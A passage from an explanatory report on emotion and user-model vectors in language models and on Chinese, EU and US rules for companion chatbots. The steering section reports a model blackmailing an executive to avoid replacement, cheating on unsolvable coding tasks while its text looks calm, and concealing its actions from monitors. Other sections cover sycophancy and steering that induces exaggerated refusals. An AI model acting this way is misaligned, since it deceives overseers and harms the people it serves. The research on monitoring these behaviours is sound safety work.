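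The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.11. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector rose at the marker, whatever emotion the user had expressed. Scores at the marker also predicted the emotional content of the reply better than scores at the end of the message, with correlations of 0.87 versus 0.59. So the same vector mostly represents the user's emotion while the model processes the user's words, and the assistant's emotion while the model prepares and writes the reply. In a story, it represents the current character's emotion. The researchers found no sign that the activations carry a lasting emotional state from one sentence to the next.

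The result comes from only eight prompts, but it suggests that anyone checking whether a chatbot represents a user's distress has to read the activations on the user's words. An average over the whole conversation would mix that distress with the sympathy expressed in the chatbot's replies.

### What steering did to Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues first steered the model's preferences. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and scored the activities using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low. The researchers then added a vector while the model read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point rise turns an activity's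 even chance of being chosen over another into about 77 percent. Across 35 emotions, the vectors most strongly correlated with preference also shifted it most when added (r = 0.85), which is good evidence that the original correlations were not a coincidence.

Other experiments concerned misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate and adding "calm" lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. But the effect of "angry" depended on the amount added. A moderate amount increased blackmail, while a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company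 and so lose its leverage.

In some of the programming tasks, the "desperate" vector increased cheating while the text stayed calm and methodical, so a reviewer who read only the text would have seen no sign of the vector's influence. Anthropic suggests monitoring such vectors as an early warning and cautions that training a model to suppress emotional language might teach it to hide the pattern without removing it.

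One example in Anthropic's summary involves the kind of product that worries researchers in this field. A user asked for help increasing engagement among young, lower-income people who show "high-spending behavior", and the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning. This was a single conversation, and the summary reports no steering for it, so we can't tell whether the vector's activity affected the answer.

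The researchers call these patterns *functional emotions* because they influence the model's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything, and that the mechanisms may be quite unlike those in a brain. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologist Goldenberg (2026) accepts that the researchers make no claim about feeling, but asks what it would take for such patterns to serve the functions that emotions serve in people.

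### Positive emotion and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence sycophancy. According to *The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong that repeats part of the work on other models, they linked vectors such as "happy", "loving" and "calm" to sycophancy, and found that suppressing positive emotion reduced sycophancy but made Claude harsher. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions?* likewise reports that these three patterns led Claude to agree with inaccurate statements.

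The post's own experiments used two open models, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. A separate model wrote 100 prompts containing delusions, bad business ideas, faulty code and similar claims, and another judged whether each reply wrongly agreed. Without steering, Qwen wrongly agreed in about 20 percent of its replies and Gemma in 17 percent. Adding the average of the "happy", "loving" and "proud" vectors increased sycophancy in both models. Steering in the opposite direction made Qwen harsher, as it had Claude, but did not make Gemma harsher.

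In the post's next test, positive emotion raised sycophancy even without the part it shared with people-pleasing. A vector for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing raised sycophancy to about 80 percent in Qwen and 62 percent in Gemma, but it no longer did so without the part it shared with positive emotion. According to the post, approval-seeking therefore does not drive sycophancy.

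That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The post describes the remainder as lowering sycophancy, but in Qwen the rate fell only from about 20 percent to about 18, or two prompts in a hundred. The subtraction also assumes that the shared part belongs to positive emotion, when it could as easily be the approval-seeking that positive emotion contains.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced the emotion vectors of three open models to two directions: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. On a set of political questions, Llama 3.1 agreed with the user's stated opinion 78 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 61 percent when they lowered arousal and rose to 84 percent when they raised it, while shifting the model along nine random directions had almost no effect. Lowering valence reduced agreement to 47 percent.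 But on a survey of opinions about language technology, raising and lowering valence both reduced agreement, so raising valence doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

Sun and colleagues also suggest why emotional steering changes behaviour. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually begin with words such as "I can't", while its compliant replies often begin with "Here" or "Yes". These words lie in different emotional regions of the model's vocabulary, so steering towards an emotion makes some of them more likely. When the researchers froze the scores of 21 such tokens after the first position, the refusal rate fell from 86.5 to 26 percent. Freezing the scores of 21 random tokens had no effect.

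The paper describes this experiment only for refusals. If sycophancy works the same way, a happier model might agree more because cheerful replies tend to open with "Yes", not because it represents the user differently. An engineer who treated the emotion as the cause would then correct the wrong thing.

### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. People describe situations in emotional terms, so a vector made from stories about desperation may represent being stuck with few options left rather than the emotion itself. Whether it represents the situation or the emotion, the vector should respond to desperate stories, and adding it should change behaviour.

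Peiris searches Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, for cases that separate the two. When that model repeatedly failed at a task, the "desperate" vector rose, and it fell once the model found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. In one case the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose while the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

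Emotion probes built from 171 vectors cannot detect a pattern at right angles to all of them. Anthropic analysed two episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. The analysis used features that an algorithm had extracted from the activations without a list of emotions, and these features concerned concealment and avoiding suspicion. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the same episodes. If the probes showed no change while the other features were active, emotion monitoring would miss this kind of behaviour. The system card does not report that comparison. Similarly, a chatbot trained on approval could produce a manipulative reply without unusual activity in its emotion vectors.

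### Persona vectors

The same subtraction works for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, a method from Chen and colleagues (2025) that needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure averages the model's activations over replies that show the trait and over replies that don't, then subtracts the second average from the first. Developers can add the resulting vector to strengthen the trait or subtract it to suppress the trait, without retraining the model. The textbook also lists monitoring as a use of these vectors, and notes that suppression could correct unwanted changes from further training.

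A developer training a chatbot on user approval could make a sycophancy vector before training starts and use it to score the model's replies at regular intervals. If the average score rose from 0.4 to 0.9 after the developer added thumbs-up ratings to the reward, the developer would have reason to stop and test the model, even if users liked the new version.

The developer could also score the training data in advance. Suppose replies with a thumbs-up average 0.9 on the vector, while the model's usual replies to the same messages average 0.4. Training on the approved replies would then probably make the model more sycophantic, and the developer could check the highest-scoring examples first. This might have helped Williams and colleagues, whose judge model did not stop their chatbots from learning harmful habits. A slight tendency is easier to see in the average of thousands of replies than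 in any single reply. However, the vector might miss unhelpful warmth or misplaced reassurance if the texts used to make it did not treat them as sycophancy.

Subtracting a direction from a model's activations to correct one behaviour can also change others, because the direction usually represents something else as well. A developer who suppresses sycophancy this way would need to repeat the ordinary tests of accuracy, tone and refusals at each strength of subtraction.

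### The model's picture of its user

An emotion vector contains little information about the user. Work on *user models*, a language model's internal representations of its user, began with demographics. A 2024 prototype used probes on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to estimate what the model represented about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It displayed the estimates on a dashboard beside the chat, and users could change them.

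Wattenberg, Viégas and Chen (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, measured how a user's attributes change a language model's internal representation, and then how changing that representation changes the model's reply. They report that the representation has a causal effect on the reply. Because real data was scarce, they used conversations in which language models played the users, so the cues to a user's attributes may be more stereotyped than those real people give.

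Garg's reanalysis of four influential claims about what language models represent, including users' demographics, gives a further reason for caution. It compares each probe with a baseline calculated from the text alone. Some of the claims hold up, but the text largely explains others. This is a serious problem for probes of vulnerability, because messages from distressed people often contain words that a simple program could recognise.

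Later studies cover more than demographics. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) trains probes for 13 attributes in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It steers the models using the difference between the average activations for two kinds of user, with random directions as a comparison. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate decoder to translate a model's activations into statements of its beliefs about the user. As an example of the danger, they describe a chatbot that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. They report that the decoder outperforms asking the model directly, works in new contexts, and predicts how the model behaves after researchers edit its activations.

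The study in this field most directly relevant to chatbots is *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, by Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026). They suspected that models flatter people because the models wrongly assume people want reassurance. They gave models requests for personal advice and asked each model what the user was probably looking for. Across the datasets on personal advice and conflict, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. For posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, it appeared in 28 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 27 percent of Gemini's. In a sample of general chatbot use, the most common phrases mostly concerned creative writing.

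The researchers then had the models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions. GPT-4o scored a user whose boyfriend had deleted all his photos of her at 0.8 for seeking validation and 0.85 for seeking emotional support. The researchers trained probes on these scores and used the probes' directions to steer the models towards less sycophancy. Most directions had the predicted effect. The exception was "seeking objectivity", which had the opposite effect, so a probe's name does not guarantee what steering with it will do.

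A survey suggested that the models' assumptions are often wrong. People expected more objective and informative answers from an AI system than from another person to the same questions. Models learn largely from conversations between people, which may be why they reassure too readily. If so, some sycophancy comes from human writing and would exist even without training on approval. Seeking validation is also different from being vulnerable, since a confident person may want praise and a desperate person may want facts.

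Cheng and colleagues began by asking the models. Probes are still needed because a model can answer sensibly about a user by drawing a new inference from the message, whether or not the same inference shaped its reply. Models are also poor at reporting what researchers have done to their activations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a direction for pain into small models at four strengths and asked about it in three ways. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the model never called it pain.

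### A proposed test for vulnerability

Researchers could apply these methods to the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage gullible users, and test whether it represents a user's vulnerability and whether that representation changes its reply. This experiment is a proposal.

Researchers would start with pairs of conversations that differ only in how vulnerable the user is, like the two versions of the cook who shouted at his family. They would subtract the average activations on the independent users' messages from those on the gullible users' messages to get a vulnerability vector. They would then test the vector on people whose vulnerability shows in other ways, such as a recent bereavement or repeated requests for permission. Comparing the results with a baseline that uses only the wording of the messages would show how much information the model's activations add.

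They would then add the vector while the chatbot reads an independent user's message, and remove it while the chatbot reads a gullible user's. Adding the vector might raise the rate of harmful replies to independent users from 2 to 40 percent, while adding a random vector of the same length raises it only to 3 percent. If removing the vector also sharply reduced harmful replies to gullible users, the results would be strong evidence that the chatbot's representation of the user determines whom it harms.

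The original Llama model should go through the same test. If it represents vulnerability just as clearly and responds with extra care, then training on approval changed what the chatbot does when it recognises vulnerable people, rather than teaching it to recognise them. Deleting the representation to fix this would also remove the extra care. If the original model has no such representation, training created one, and the developer should look for what in the reward made it useful.

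RLVER, the model rewarded for a simulated user's mood, would suit a similar experiment because every simulated user has one of eight known intentions. Researchers could build a vector by contrasting users who want praise with users who want criticism, then add it while the model answers someone who wants criticism. If the model then praised the same conduct more, that would show that it adjusts its judgement to what it expects the user to enjoy.

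### Unnamed concepts, side effects and closed models

A vulnerability vector would fail on the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on users who differed only in favourite colour. Researchers could instead compare the activations just before harmful replies with those just before harmless ones, and work out what the difference represents. But they would need to find enough harmful replies, which is hard when only 2 percent of users receive them.

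Steering can also have unintended effects. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, reducing valence cut Llama's agreement on political questions from 78 to 47 percent, but the same reduction raised its refusals from 8 to 55 percent on a test suite designed to expose exaggerated caution. At the highest steering strengths they report, between 29 and 94 percent of outputs in the refusal tests were abnormal text, depending on the direction, compared with under 2 percent at less than half that strength. A change in sycophancy at high strength may therefore mean only that the model has stopped answering properly.

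*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steers language models that play users and finds that stronger steering generally makes them express their assigned profiles less. A judge model ranked four steering strengths by how clearly each showed a given trait, with 1 the clearest. For depth of inquiry, the average rank worsened from 2.19 without steering to 2.84 at the highest strength. Researchers who steer a simulator to make it more realistic could therefore also weaken the differences between vulnerable and independent users that they want to study.

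Reading emotion concepts requires access to the model's activations. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, an attempt to repeat Anthropic's work in Llama 3.1, notes that Anthropic released no code and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's parameters are closed. Outsiders can study open models, but they would want to examine a commercial chatbot's training on users' reactions, and open models have not had the same training. Researchers could audit feeds such as Facebook's and X's with a browser extension, but to find out whether a commercial chatbot represents its users as vulnerable, they need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it.

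## Legal supervision in China, the European Union and the United States

In April 2026, five Chinese government departments, including the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July. The Measures govern chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. According to *‘Like my lover’*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, China is the first major jurisdiction with rules specifically for AI that simulates romantic or family bonds. European and American laws partly overlap with the Measures, but the laws differ in how much a supervisor can inspect a system's reward, training data, outputs and effect on users.

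### What the Interim Measures require

The law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 has published a complete Japanese translation of the final text of China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interactive services, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also do this.

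Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 forbids them from making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. A company that rewarded its chatbot only for users' moods could truthfully say that dependence was never its goal. It could still break Article 8 if the chatbot learned to create dependence, as the simulated recommenders learned to polarise users. But Article 8 also appears to require damage to real relationships, which a regulator would struggle to prove without following users for months.

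Other duties are easier to check. Under Article 18, providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this prominently to anyone who shows signs of excessive dependence. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), lists this reminder among the duties towards dependent users, but Article 18 applies it to all users. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation. This would cover many of the manipulative replies to "goodbye" that researchers found in companion apps.

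In a crisis, the provider's duty depends on how serious the danger is. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the person to seek help. If the user is clearly threatening suicide or facing a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at registration. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* (Sofi, 2026) describes the December 2025 draft as requiring a human moderator to step in when a user mentioned suicide. The final text doesn't specify that a human must intervene.

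The final rule on training data also looks narrower than the draft, which by Sofi's account required separate consent before a company could train on any logs of emotional interaction. Article 16 now requires that consent only for conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information. A diagnosis of depression would probably qualify, but "I had an awful day" might not, and a thumbs-up almost certainly wouldn't. Companies can still train on sensitive conversations with consent, although a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, describes the article as a ban. Article 11 requires companies to assess the safety of any synthetic data they train on, which would presumably include conversations with simulated users like RLVER's.

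### What the Chinese regulator receives

Providers must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when they launch a service, change it significantly, or reach either a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The company does the assessment itself, although ACS's *China bans AI relationships with humans* refers to "government safety assessments". Officials review the reports on paper each year. If a company has not done its assessment properly, they can order a new one or visit the company.

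The assessment must cover training data, crisis handling, protection for children and older people, complaints, and how many people use the service and for how long. The list doesn't include the reward, or any measure of dependence or loneliness. An official could learn from the assessment that users talk to a chatbot for three hours a day, but not whether they have stopped seeing friends.

Other rules might reveal the reward a chatbot is trained on. The Measures require companies to review their own algorithms and file information about them with the regulator. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Measures together with new rules on ethics reviews of AI, which China also introduced in the spring. According to Latham & Watkins, the ethics rules require an expert review for some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. A reviewer could ask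 what the chatbot's training rewards, but whether anyone does will depend on how officials apply the rules.

Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan, or about 30,000 dollars, if the violation endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. These sums are trivial for a large company, so the regulator's power to shut down a service is a much greater threat.

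### Companies withdrew their companions

Several large companies removed companion features before or on the day the Measures took effect. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chatbot Qwen planned to disable its human-like agents on 10 July and its other agents on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao, which had 382 million monthly users in June, announced that it would end its custom agents on 15 July, citing "product function adjustments". Tencent's Yuanbao had already withdrawn its own in June, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. NetEase announced it would close Miaoshi, a separate companion app. IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'* notes that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or suspended features rather than immediately redesigning them.

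The Measures did not require ByteDance to remove companion characters from Doubao. They ban virtual partners and relatives for minors but allow them for adults. ByteDance invited Doubao's users to move their characters to its companion app, Maoxiang, which suggests that it was separating companions from its main product rather than giving them up. Keeping them in Doubao might have brought a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users under the new rules. This is a guess about the company's motives, but it would explain why ByteDance removed features that the law allows.

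Many users were distraught. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a 24-year-old student, Li, who talked to a character based on a video game for more than five hours a day. She said it had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Another user, Chen, had modelled an agent on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it in about eight months. The agent became an addiction and made her cling to the past, but she said she would gladly pay to have it back.

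Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that she would rather see platforms better regulated than banned outright. She wants companies to give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere. The Measures only require companies to give advance notice of a closure, or announce it promptly if notice is impossible, and to let users copy past conversations. Users doubted that a character moved to Maoxiang would be the same one they knew, because the two apps' servers are not connected.

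Business Standard's *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* reports on a campaign urging users to complain to the authorities and the companies. It quotes a designer who suspects that the government wants women to have more children. The only evidence the article gives for her suspicion is China's known concern about its birth rate. The Measures' stated aims are to protect national security, the public interest and people's legal rights.

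The title of TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* quotes a therapist's view of such restrictions. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek social comfort. The short-term experiments on loneliness support the therapist's point, but they don't show that months of use are safe. Because millions of people lost their companions within days of each other, researchers could compare their later loneliness with that of people whose apps stayed open. This would be better evidence than farewell messages, which come from the most attached users.

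### The European Union

The EU has no law specifically for companion chatbots. As Ifländer and colleagues point out, its AI Act explicitly mentions emotions only in connection with systems that recognise them from biometric data, such as faces and voices. Since February 2025, the Act has banned these systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would probably cover Tega, the robot that read preschool children's faces while tutoring them in Spanish, even if it helped them learn.

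Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must document their training data and what the system is designed to optimise for, so an inspector could ask to see the reward. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems, including emotion recognition, and to August 2028 for others.

The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether distortion is the aim or the effect, so a company could be liable for behaviour its chatbot learned in training. Significant harm is difficult to prove, though. The case would be strong if a chatbot told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine, but probably not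 if it delayed a user's goodbye by three or four messages.

Since August 2026, providers must also make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Ifländer and colleagues doubt that such notices help, because a rational reminder can hardly correct an emotion. They cite research in which some people still took a chatbot for a human after being told otherwise, but this shows that notices can fail to inform people. A Chinese user quoted by AFP, who wrote of falling in love with "a string of code", illustrates their argument better, because this user knew the facts and became attached anyway.

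For social media feeds, the Digital Services Act gives supervisors much more access. It places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess the risks their services pose, including serious harm to mental well-being, and explain how their recommender systems contribute. They must also reduce these risks, pay for an independent audit, and offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling users.

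The European Commission can require such a platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. These powers would have let a regulator ask Facebook in 2017 why an angry reaction was worth five likes, and what its data scientists had found. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks, whereas the researchers who audited X from outside had to rely on browser extensions. However, a companion chatbot that talks with users privately does not clearly count as an online platform, because the law defines platforms as services that spread users' content to the public.

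Companies can also follow IEEE 7014, a voluntary standard on the ethics of "emulated empathy" that an international engineering association published in 2024. It covers systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states, so it applies to chatbots trained on users' emotional responses even when they fall outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition. Inspectors cannot enforce the standard unless a law or contract makes it binding.

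### California and New York

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) compares how two American state laws define companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both laws exclude customer service systems, and California's also excludes video game characters and standalone voice assistants.

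New York and California impose narrower duties than China. Both states require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, while California requires reminders every three hours only for minors. From July 2027, companies in California must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Neither law gives officials access to the reward or the training data.

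Penalties in American states can nevertheless exceed China's. New York's attorney general can seek up to 15,000 dollars a day, so a penalty would reach the Chinese maximum in two days. California lets people who have been harmed sue for damages. A lawsuit may also reveal more than an inspection, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, including any that describe what it trained the chatbot to maximise.

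The best-known cases have not yet produced a ruling on that question. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits brought by families of teenagers who had died by suicide, on undisclosed terms. Sofi notes that Character.AI had by then banned minors and improved its detection of self-harm, but had not fundamentally changed its optimisation for engagement. Other cases continue. Rijo reports that Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026, and ACS describes a lawsuit by seven families who claim that ChatGPT was psychologically manipulative.

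The US Constitution limits how far American states can copy China's rules. Sofi suggests that courts might treat a rule about how a chatbot must respond to distress as a restriction on speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law requiring platforms to assess and restrict content for children probably violated the First Amendment. A timer that interrupts every conversation after two hours would be easier to defend, because it does not depend on what anyone says.

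### One chatbot under three regimes

Suppose a company offers adults a text-based companion chatbot that remembers their conversations and asks about their day. A language model scores the mood of each message, and the company trains the chatbot to raise that score by the end of the conversation.

In China, the company would have to submit a safety assessment at launch, collect emergency contacts, remind users of the time and let them leave. It would need separate consent to train on sensitive conversations. It could keep the mood reward as long as the chatbot did not learn to foster dependence in the way Article 8 forbids.

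In the EU, the company would have to make clear that the companion is an AI and avoid harmful manipulation. The companion would not count as an emotion recognition system, because it reads mood from text. If the company switched to a camera or analysed tone of voice, it would face the high-risk duties from December 2027, although the reward would still be the user's mood. If the company had also built the underlying general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office could already ask what that model was designed to optimise for.

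In California and New York, a company would need a procedure for responding to suicidal users and would have to give the required notices, but it could train its system on users' moods without telling a regulator.

| Law | Reward | Training data | Outputs | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Perhaps, through algorithm filings and ethics reviews | Yes, in the safety assessment | Yes | Hours of use, complaints and crises |
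| EU AI Act | Only for high-risk systems or general-purpose models | Only for high-risk systems or general-purpose models | Yes, if officials suspect manipulation | Only as proof of harm |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, but only on very large platforms | Yes, but only on very large platforms | Yes, but only on very large platforms | Yearly risk assessment |
| California's SB 243 | No | No | Notices and crisis replies | Number of crisis referrals |
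| New York's law | No | No | Notices and crisis replies | No |

None of these laws specifically requires the company to compare the chatbot with a version trained without the mood reward, or to ask the same users months later how often they see friends. Chinese officials could perhaps demand such a study under the assessment's final item, which covers "other" important content.

### The case against regulation

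Li's account shows that rules can remove something people value. The companies are partly responsible, but lawmakers have to expect them to make such choices. When a feature earns little and vague rules could lead to an order to shut it down, withdrawing it is the cheapest way to comply. The law professor Angela Zhang told Business Standard that she doubts the Measures will seriously hold back companion services, because companies are developing alternatives. If she is right, the people who suffer a lasting loss will mainly be those attached to a particular character.

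The vagueness of "dependence" is a more serious problem. Li and Chen both used their companions heavily, but Li described hers as a help while Chen's became an addiction. A company that looked only at hours of use could not tell these cases apart. To distinguish them, it would have to analyse what people say about their lives, so a rule meant to limit emotional influence could lead companies to analyse users' emotions more closely. Sofi warns that continuous monitoring of users' psychological state raises concerns about surveillance.

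Scope was another worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final exemptions help, but it is still unclear whether "continuing emotional interaction" covers a general chatbot that some people use as a friend. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, support regulation but criticise the final text for loose definitions and for not making clear which companies it regulates. They also object that it identifies vulnerable people by a single criterion, and propose taking mental state into account. The experiments with gameable users support this proposal, since a lonely 35-year-old may be easier to exploit than a contented 75-year-old.

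Small companies would bear the highest cost per user. If compliance cost a million yuan a year, Doubao would pay less than one hundredth of a yuan per monthly user, while a company with 10,000 users would pay 100 yuan per user. China's user thresholds do not exempt small companies, because every launch requires an assessment. According to figures cited by Rijo, 337 companion apps earned 82 million dollars worldwide in the first half of 2025, and the top tenth took 89 percent of the category's revenue. If that share held for those six months, the other 300 or so apps earned an average of about 30,000 dollars each.

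Exempting small companies would leave their users unprotected, and an app with 10,000 users can still harm some of them badly. But some duties cost much more to meet than others. A two-hour reminder needs only a timer, and letting people leave needs little more. Detecting dependence requires staff, monitoring and a definition of dependence, which regulators have not yet supplied.
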